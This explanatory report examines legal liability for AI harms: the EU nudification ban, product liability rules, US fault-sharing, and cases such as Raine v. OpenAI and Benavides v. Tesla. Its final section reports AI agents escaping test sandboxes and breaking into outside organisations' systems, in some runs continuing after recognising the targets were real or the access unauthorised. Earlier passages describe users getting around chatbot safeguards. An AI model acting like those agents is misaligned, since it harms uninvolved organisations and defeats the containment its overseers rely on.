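None of the original bans depended on whether a provider had built in enough safeguards. This changed in 2026, after a scandal over sexual images.

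### Grok and the question of whose failure it was

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of real women to show them undressed or in bikinis. Grok complied in many cases and posted the pictures publicly.

The company first treated this as misuse. X's safety team announced that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X then restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced technical measures to stop that account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

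These measures made it harder to blame only the users, because X evidently had some control over what Grok produced. They do not prove that X could have blocked every such image from the start, but requests to undress women were easy to predict because "nudification" apps, built only for that purpose, were already common.

Regulators focused more on the company's decisions. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its service. The Commission was investigating a possible governance failure, though users had still committed the misuse.

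EU law did not yet have a specific rule for AI systems that make such images. According to Euronews (2026), the EU had treated nudification mainly as a content, privacy and transparency issue. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include a ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) connects the agreement to the outrage over Grok. The timing is consistent with that connection, but it does not show that the ban depended on the outrage.

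### What the nudification ban requires

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material, with exceptions for work such as police investigations and safety testing.

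The amending regulation gives providers and deployers different duties.

| Party | What the ban prohibits | What it does not prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a nudification app | Marketing a system whose intended purpose is to make such images without consent | Marketing an app with reliable means of collecting and proving the depicted person's consent |
| Provider of a general image generator | Marketing a system for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks adequate safeguards | Marketing a system with reasonable and adequate safeguards |
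| Deployer | Using any system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material", including by getting around its safeguards | Using a poorly protected system for lawful work, or making such an image by accident |

The provider of a general image generator can no longer rely on having intended its product for holiday photos. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage the risk of foreseeable misuse. The new ban can make it illegal to market a product if misuse is foreseeable and safeguards are poor, even if the product would not otherwise be high-risk.

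The provider has several possible defences. The prohibited result must be reproducible, so a one-off image is not enough. It must also be possible without significant technical modification, which should protect a developer if somebody extensively alters its model. And the provider needs only safeguards that are reasonable for the system. The regulation's preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

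The provider must also allow for predictable attempts to get around its safeguards, and correct misuse it observes or learns about. If users discover that Grok refuses "undress her" but accepts another phrase, the company might fairly say it didn't foresee the first such image, but that excuse would be much weaker after people had reported the workaround.

Official guidance will partly determine what counts as adequate. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

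The ban would probably not have covered many of the images in the Grok scandal. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly naked people if their intimate parts are not visible and they are not engaged in sexually explicit activity. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini would usually fall outside the ban, though it may humiliate her and break other laws.

The new classification also raises the maximum fine. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum for breaking the ban as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to mark AI-generated content is €15 million or 3%. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million for an unmarked deepfake and up to €140 million for a banned practice.

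The change of legal category changed who had a duty, even though the images and the people requesting them could be the same. For providers, the AI Act is now close to the ASTRA taxonomy, which treats malicious deepfakes as a design problem. But the Act still treats a deployer's deliberate use as a separate wrong.

### Private users

The ban on use applies only to deployers, so it does not cover purely private use. An advertising agency that makes a fake nude of a celebrity for a campaign breaks the AI Act, but a man who makes a fake nude of his former girlfriend for his own amusement does not, even though he chose the victim and asked for the image.

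The Act can reach his conduct only indirectly. The provider's duty to install safeguards does not depend on who is using the system, so the company that sold him the generator may have broken the law even though he did not break the same one. The preamble leaves criminal prosecution and national remedies open, and several other laws can reach him:

- EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to criminalise making and then publicly sharing certain sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. They have until June 2027 to comply. The directive does not require them to punish someone who makes such an image and keeps it.
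- National law may let the victim sue to protect her image, privacy or dignity.
- Data-protection law may apply if he publishes the picture to the world, but it generally exempts purely personal activities.

Some countries outside the EU make it a crime just to create a sexual deepfake. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, explains that England and Wales have made it an offence to intentionally create or solicit an intimate image of someone without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The word "solicit" is useful where AI is involved, because a court need not decide whether the user or the chatbot created the image. In South Korea, creating a sexual deepfake can lead to up to seven years in prison, and possessing or watching one can lead to up to three years.

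These laws hold the user responsible for the wrongdoing, while the AI Act holds the provider responsible for failing to prevent the harm. Both can apply to the same image, so both parties can be liable.

### Parties that the ban may miss

Much of the harm occurs far from large companies like X. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. The phrase "associated with it" is important because live manipulated images existed for only eight members. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's biography or portrait.

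The ban covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. A gateway site that only links to someone else's tool arguably does none of these. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 5, but responsibility for an altered model can still be hard to assign. If a hobbyist has to make significant technical changes before a model will produce nudes, the original developer has a defence, and the hobbyist may have one too. Under the Act, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge, and someone who posts the altered model online as a pastime may not be acting commercially. A person who downloads it for private use is not a deployer, so the image could harm a real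 woman without anyone having broken the Act.

Enforcement is a separate problem. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU after the ban came into force. The article appeared only one day after the ban began, so it is weak evidence of how well regulators will enforce it. But Shultz and colleagues found that most of the harm is on small sites, often based outside the EU, where a large fine may be hard to collect. They would also give duties to app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, since these firms can cut off a site even when regulators cannot reach its owner.

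## Liability law and court disputes over defect, misuse and deployment

Fines under the AI Act go to public authorities, so people harmed by an AI system must rely on liability law for compensation. The claimant usually argues that the product was defective or that a company was careless. The defendant often replies that somebody misused the product. How much this defence helps depends on where the case is heard and who misused the product.

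### Defective software in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive it replaces. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

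The new EU Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal*.

Under Article 7 of the new EU directive on defective products, software is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the instructions, the needs of the intended users and any cybersecurity rules. Orrick's *New EU Directive Modernizes Defective Product Liability to Address New Technologies* (2025) identifies the product's ability to keep learning after its sale as a new factor that is especially important for AI. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that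 behaviour causes.

That rule closes much of the responsibility gap that Matthias described, at least for compensation. The executive left waiting by the self-adjusting lift in Matthias's example would still get nothing, because the Directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or private data, and the losses that follow from them. A job applicant ranked last by a biased tool would have to rely on equality law instead.

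A court must also consider the "reasonably foreseeable use" of the product. The preamble to the European Union directive extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer therefore has less power to decide what counts as misuse under the directive than under the AI Act, because its documents are only part of the evidence.

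A breach of the AI Act can still help a claimant prove a defect. Under Article 10 of the Directive, courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If a regulator found that an AI medical device fell short of the AI Act's robustness standard, an injured patient could try to use that finding to shift the burden of proof to the manufacturer. Courts must also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to obey an order to disclose relevant evidence. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

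The Directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, which could cause trouble for claims about chatbots. A developer might argue that harmful advice from its chatbot is only information. The claimant would answer that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice. The Directive does not settle which description is right.

### Modified products and other people's mistakes

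Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it into service, becomes liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or increases the risk.

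Suppose a company buys robots that carry meals to hospital patients, retrains them to lift the patients, and sells them on. If a robot drops someone because of the retraining, the company is liable as the manufacturer. If the original battery catches fire, the company can avoid liability by proving that the retraining did not affect the battery. The original manufacturer is then liable for the fire.

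The first manufacturer would also remain liable for a defect in the lifting software if it had authorised the retraining, because the change would then be within its control. It is liable for defects in its own updates and for failing to supply updates that the product needs to stay safe. DataGuidance notes that an AI system's continuous learning can count as a substantial modification.

The developer of a general-purpose model may be liable as the maker of a defective component, unless it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. If two firms are both liable, the victim can claim the full loss from either, and the firms can then dispute their shares.

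Under Article 13, a victim's own fault can reduce or eliminate a manufacturer's liability for a defective product, but a third party's fault cannot. For example, a defective delivery robot might injure a pedestrian, who loses €100,000, partly because the shop operating it skipped a safety check. The manufacturer still owes the pedestrian the full €100,000, though national law may let it recover part of the money from the shop. If the pedestrian had instead climbed onto the moving robot for a dare, a court could reduce the award or refuse it altogether.

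A manufacturer can therefore gain much more by showing that the victim misused its product than by showing that a deployer did. Misuse by a deployer could still defeat the claim at an earlier stage, if the use was so strange that the product would not count as defective.

The shop itself is not liable under the Directive, because it only used the robot. The pedestrian would have to sue the shop under national law and normally prove that it was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission has since withdrawn the proposal, as Orrick notes.

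Some politicians want to revive the idea. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents. They think neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when a large company's experiment causes harm. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has maintained that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks of autonomous agents. Companies can be punished under the Act for creating such risks, but this does not compensate businesses that have lost money, and the Product Liability Directive covers only individuals.

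### Dividing a loss of $100,000

US states have different rules for sharing a loss. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains the main ones using the example of a victim with a single injury worth $100,000. The victim is 1% at fault, a wealthy defendant A is 1% at fault, and a poorer defendant B is 98% at fault.

Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant pays only for its own share of the loss. If A's share of a $99,000 loss is $1,000 and B's is $98,000, but B has no money, the victim receives only $1,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole $99,000 from A, which then has to try to recover B's share. This moves the risk that a defendant cannot pay from the victim to the other defendant.

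Some states compromise by making a defendant liable for the full amount only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold, often 50% or 51%. The table uses invented percentages to show how this could work for AI. The victim is always 10% at fault and so can recover at most $90,000.

| Developer's fault | Deployer's fault | Most the developer owes: proportionate | Joint and several | Joint and several from 51% |
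|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 50% | 40% | $50,000 | $90,000 | $50,000 |
| 51% | 39% | $51,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |

With the threshold, shifting one percentage point of responsibility from the deployer to the developer raises the most the developer can owe from $50,000 to $90,000. If calling a harm "defective design" instead of "deployer error" led a jury to make that shift, the label would raise the developer's maximum liability by $40,000, though Nguyen and colleagues found that mock jurors rarely move a party across such a threshold.

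State laws also differ on how the victim's own fault affects an award. Most reduce the award in proportion, so a victim who is 1% at fault for a $100,000 loss gets $99,000. A few apply *contributory negligence*, under which the same victim gets nothing. Others bar a claim only when the victim's share of fault reaches a threshold such as 50%. Arguing that the victim misused the product may therefore reduce a developer's liability slightly in one state and eliminate it in another.

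### Colorado and California

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) sets rules specifically for developers and deployers of automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

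When someone sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws over a decision made with an AI system, fault is to be divided between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. The law that sets this rule creates no new right to sue and no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows. A rejected applicant could therefore be unable to recover the deployer's share of the damages if the deployer went bankrupt.

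Under Colorado's rule, the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If a developer sells a hiring tool for graduate jobs and an employer uses it to rank experienced nurses, the developer would owe nothing under this rule, even if it had expected that use. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, by contrast, foreseeable use counts even if the manufacturer never offered the product for it.

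As under the AI Act, the developer's sales promises count as well as its manual. The law does not bar other claims, including product liability. It also voids contract terms that would make one firm pay for discrimination resulting from the other's conduct. Without that provision, a large developer could have accepted 60% of the fault in court and used its contract to make a small employer pay that share. The provision does not protect a deployer that used the tool outside its intended purpose, provided the developer had supplied the required documentation.

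California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's office, presents the law as a guardrail that will remain effective as the technology changes.

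Under California's AB 316, a developer can no longer argue that its AI acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the AI did. In *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that machine-learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, which makes it hard for courts to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame. Yet the final text allows defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

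Supporters did not claim the law changed much. A letter published by the University of San Diego (2025) describes it as clarifying what even its opponents agreed the law should be, and the law firm Baker Botts thinks courts would probably have reached the same conclusion without it. If they are right, California has mainly banned a label that courts would have rejected on the facts.

### Raine v. OpenAI

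Few lawsuits about AI harm have produced a decision on who was responsible. A complaint contains only allegations, and a judge's refusal to dismiss the case usually means only that those allegations, if true, could support a claim. Most settlements include no finding.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that they also accuse OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model despite concerns about flattery and safety.

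OpenAI's answer in November 2025 put the responsibility on the user, Adam Raine. The company said that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, it was the way he had used ChatGPT, which it described in five ways: as misuse, and as unauthorised, unintended, unforeseeable or improper. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide* reports that the company also pointed to its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). Its lawyers argue that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

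Of the five descriptions in OpenAI's answer, "unforeseeable" helps the company much more than "unauthorised". Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it and it was the sole cause of the harm. Less extraordinary misuse can reduce the award but does not defeat the claim.

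It is also the hardest of the five to prove. A company that bans requests for advice about self-harm, and trains its chatbot to respond to them with crisis numbers, must have expected some users to raise the subject. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw the conversations but not a user's determined efforts to get around its safeguards. The 100 referrals can support either side, because they suggest both that the safeguards worked many times and that the system had many signs this user was in danger but kept talking to him.

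The terms of use would matter less in a European court, because Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive stops a manufacturer from limiting its liability to an injured person by contract. A court could still reduce the award for the victim's own fault.

A California court has grouped Raine with similar cases, coordinating twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still pursuing their cases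 when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on 1 December 2026.

The label "user misuse" fits some of these cases better than others. The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) includes a suit by First County Bank, which represents the estate of Suzanne Adams. Her son killed her and then himself, and the bank alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Adams was not the user, so OpenAI cannot reduce the award by arguing that she misused its product. It can still argue that her son's crime was the real cause.

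### The states' suits against OpenAI

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also allege that OpenAI's safeguards are easy to get around and that insiders had told the company about the dangers.

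These suits shift attention from what the user did to what the company told the public. Suppose a teenager evades a filter and comes to harm. In a claim about defective design, OpenAI can call this misuse. That defense is much weaker against a claim of deception, where the more important question is whether OpenAI told parents that the filter would protect their children. Evidence that the filter was easy to evade may even help the states, because it bears on whether the promise was true.

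The states have not yet proved any of this. Bernard and Hendrix write that large passages of the eight complaints are identical, so their number reflects coordination more than independent agreement. But each state filed in its own courts, so with Florida's suit, courts in nine states may have to consider many of the same claims and could decide them differently.

### A shooting at Florida State University

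In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim is suing OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. In her account, the product failed to stop a dangerous user.

OpenAI describes the attack as someone else's crime. It has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense is stronger than it would be in a case about a user's own death, because US courts have long been reluctant to hold one party liable for another's deliberate crime. They usually make an exception only if the crime was foreseeable or the defendant had a special duty to guard against it.

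Much therefore depends on how specific a harm the court decides OpenAI had to foresee. Although OpenAI could hardly have predicted that this man would attack this university on that day, it could easily have predicted that some of its hundreds of millions of users would ask for help with violence, and it designs its models to refuse such requests. If foreseeing that general risk is enough, the case will be about the quality of this safeguard. If the law requires knowledge of a particular plan, the widow would need to show that the conversations revealed the plan.

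The parties also disagree about whether ChatGPT's answers are protected speech. The widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The dispute resembles the European one about whether a chatbot's advice is information or part of a product. In an earlier case, a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her son's suicide. In May 2025 the judge declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and allowed her product claims about the app's design to proceed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the design was defective.

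### Moffatt v. Air Canada

After a grandmother's death in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot said passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel, so Air Canada refused to pay.

Moffatt argued that the airline had given false information. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot, and that the correct policy was available on its website. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both of the airline's arguments. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It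 found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada case shows more clearly than the other disputes how a label can affect liability. The facts were hardly in doubt, and Air Canada lost because the tribunal treated its chatbot as part of its website. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, which weakens the common argument that users should verify what a chatbot tells them.

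But the case was small, and the decision does not bind other courts or address whether the chatbot's developer should bear any of the loss. If Air Canada had bought the software from a supplier, it might have had a claim under the contract, but Moffatt would not have needed to know about it.

### Mobley v. Workday

Responsibility moved in the opposite direction in a dispute about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software, and all of them rejected him. He says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggests that no person read his application.

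Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its hiring software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that it only supplied tools and that its customers made the hiring decisions. Workday's legal classification mattered because US employment discrimination law applies to employers, employment agencies and their agents, but not to software vendors as such.

In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because it did not find workers for employers. But she accepted that it could be the employers' *agent*. Mobley, the plaintiff, alleged that employers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, which their own staff used to do. Lin distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet or an email program, which an employer might use when hiring but which plays no part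 in the decision.

The same software could be a tool, an agency or an agent, and only some of these labels led to liability. The judge based her choice of label on what the software allegedly did. If it turned out only to apply filters that each employer had set, Workday would have a much better case for calling itself a vendor.

In May 2025 she provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone. Treating Workday as an agent does not clear the employers, although Mobley did not sue them. If such a case arose under Colorado's new law, a court would have to divide the fault between Workday and the employers. Workday could not easily argue that its customers had used the tool in an unintended way, since it sells the tool for screening applicants.

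### Benavides v. Tesla

In one case, a jury divided responsibility for an accident by percentage between driver misuse and defective design. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, was killed, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

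Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, who had taken his eyes off the road and kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs agreed that McGee had been careless but argued that this was predictable. They said Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to check that they were paying attention, and had exaggerated what the system could do.

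In August 2025 the jury found the car's design defective and Tesla's warnings inadequate. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | $129 million |
| Tesla's 33% share of that compensation | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
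| Tesla's total | $242.6 million |

Florida generally applies proportionate liability, so Tesla did not have to cover McGee's share of the compensation. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have owed another $86.4 million. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, McGee would count as a third party, and the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the victims their full compensation whatever he had done. The Directive does not provide for punitive damages.

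The percentages do not show how much each party paid. McGee, the driver, had already settled with the victims for an undisclosed sum. The jury found Tesla responsible for a third of the harm, but most of what Tesla owed was punitive damages for its own conduct, which the jury did not divide with McGee. Tesla said it would appeal the verdict, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn it.

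The case is good evidence that a developer can be liable for a defective design even when the jury finds that the driver misused the system. It is weaker evidence of how other juries would divide the blame. Tesla has settled other suits over fatal Autopilot crashes before trial, including one by the family of Walter Huang in 2024, and the cases that reach a jury may differ from those that settle. The jury also heard the labels together with weeks of evidence about the crash, so we can't tell from its verdict whether the 33% figure would have changed if the lawyers had described the same facts differently.

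## AI agents that entered outside systems during tests in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models did roughly what they had been instructed to do, but on systems outside the test. No user had wanted the break-ins and no customer was involved, so these companies could not point to a driver or a user, as the companies sued over Autopilot and ChatGPT could.

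The models were running as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. Developers test how well agents can hack to learn what safeguards a model needs before release. They usually run these tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents away from real systems.

### What the three companies disclosed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a July hacking test with 898 tasks, 198 of which the company's models had never solved. Agents that got stuck escaped the sandbox, shared findings on an improvised message board and searched outside services for the answers. Their main target was Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Most agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which DW described as recently launched.

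Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the California attorney general's claim that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its servers. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other models, datasets or applications that customers use. OpenAI afterwards locked away the internal model, paused some training and made monitoring compulsory for tests of its most capable models.

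The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, its model Claude had entered real systems belonging to three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the internet open.

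| Claude model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Put harmful software online that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's systems | Considered the possibility, but concluded that it was in a simulation |
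| Internal research model | Compromised one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic halted all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers.

Google confirmed its case on 18 September. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini models reached the open internet and entered three companies' servers in May, while Irregular was testing them. The test was apparently misconfigured, and Gemini reportedly took no information. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Meta had also reported a similar incident.

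### Four labels for the same kind of event

The usual risk categories fit these incidents badly. The incidents were not misuse, because the only people giving instructions were testers doing their jobs. Nobody has traced the break-ins to bad data. "Robustness failure" describes the sandboxes better than the models, which were more capable than their testers had allowed for. "Governance failure" fits best, since both OpenAI and Anthropic admit that they were not monitoring these tests properly, but it describes little of what the models did.

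Other labels are available, and they point to different parties.

| Label | What went wrong | Party it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The model knowingly did something its developer did not want | The developer, for how it trained the model |
| Mistake | The model did not know that it was doing harm | Nobody in particular, or whoever misinformed the model |
| Insecure test set-up | The sandbox was open, or the model could break out of it | Whoever built and checked the sandbox, which may be a contractor |
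| Unauthorised access | Someone entered a computer system without permission | The intruder, but nobody can sue or prosecute a model, so in practice the company that ran it |

OpenAI classified its agents' attack on Hugging Face as misalignment. The agents' written reasoning supports this, because one noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Other agents refused to take part. The "by Mistake" in Claims Journal's headline *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) is therefore accurate about the company, which had not planned an attack, but wrong about many of the agents.

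The word "misaligned" suggests that the model was at fault, but OpenAI also accepted considerable responsibility. It said that the incident "should never have occurred". In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the warning did not reach the people who handled a related security incident in July. OpenAI also had software that monitors its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI is clearly the responsible party under Calabresi's test, which assigns responsibility to whoever could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost.

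OpenAI's follow-up experiments also make it hard to separate the model from its set-up. The model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Harm on this scale required both a flaw in the model and a missing safeguard, and the label "misalignment" draws attention to the flaw in the model.

Anthropic preferred the third label, describing its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). It reasoned that Claude had been told, falsely, that everything within reach was simulated. This is convincing for much of what happened but weaker for Opus 4.7, which kept attacking after it recognised a real company. Anthropic says the models that carried on assumed the real target was part of the challenge, but in its detailed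 account, this reasoning appears in only two of the four Opus runs. It also concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were "short of ideal behavior" whatever the model believed.

Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular, which supplied the test environment, could have checked the internet connection and read the logs. Anthropic could have used the label "faulty set-up" to shift responsibility to Irregular, but it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It thereby accepted a duty to repair the testing process, though the words "as if" leave open who was to blame and who should pay the three organisations.

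Google explained the incident as something close to a mistake. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to Google, Gemini had used credentials it believed were within the scope of the test. Kerns's article attributes the incident to human error in a test that Irregular ran. This moves attention further from the developer than either of the other accounts, though Google, like Anthropic, relied on a contractor's sandbox to contain its model.

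The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor whose automated summaries call both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases malfunctions. That label does not distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in what surrounded it, which is the difference the two companies stress most.

### Does the AI Act reach a model that nobody can buy?

The AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point.

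Article 2(8) makes an exception for testing "in real world conditions". A regulator could argue that OpenAI's test met this description once its agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the argument is weak because the exception is meant for planned trials, and nobody planned to test the agents there.

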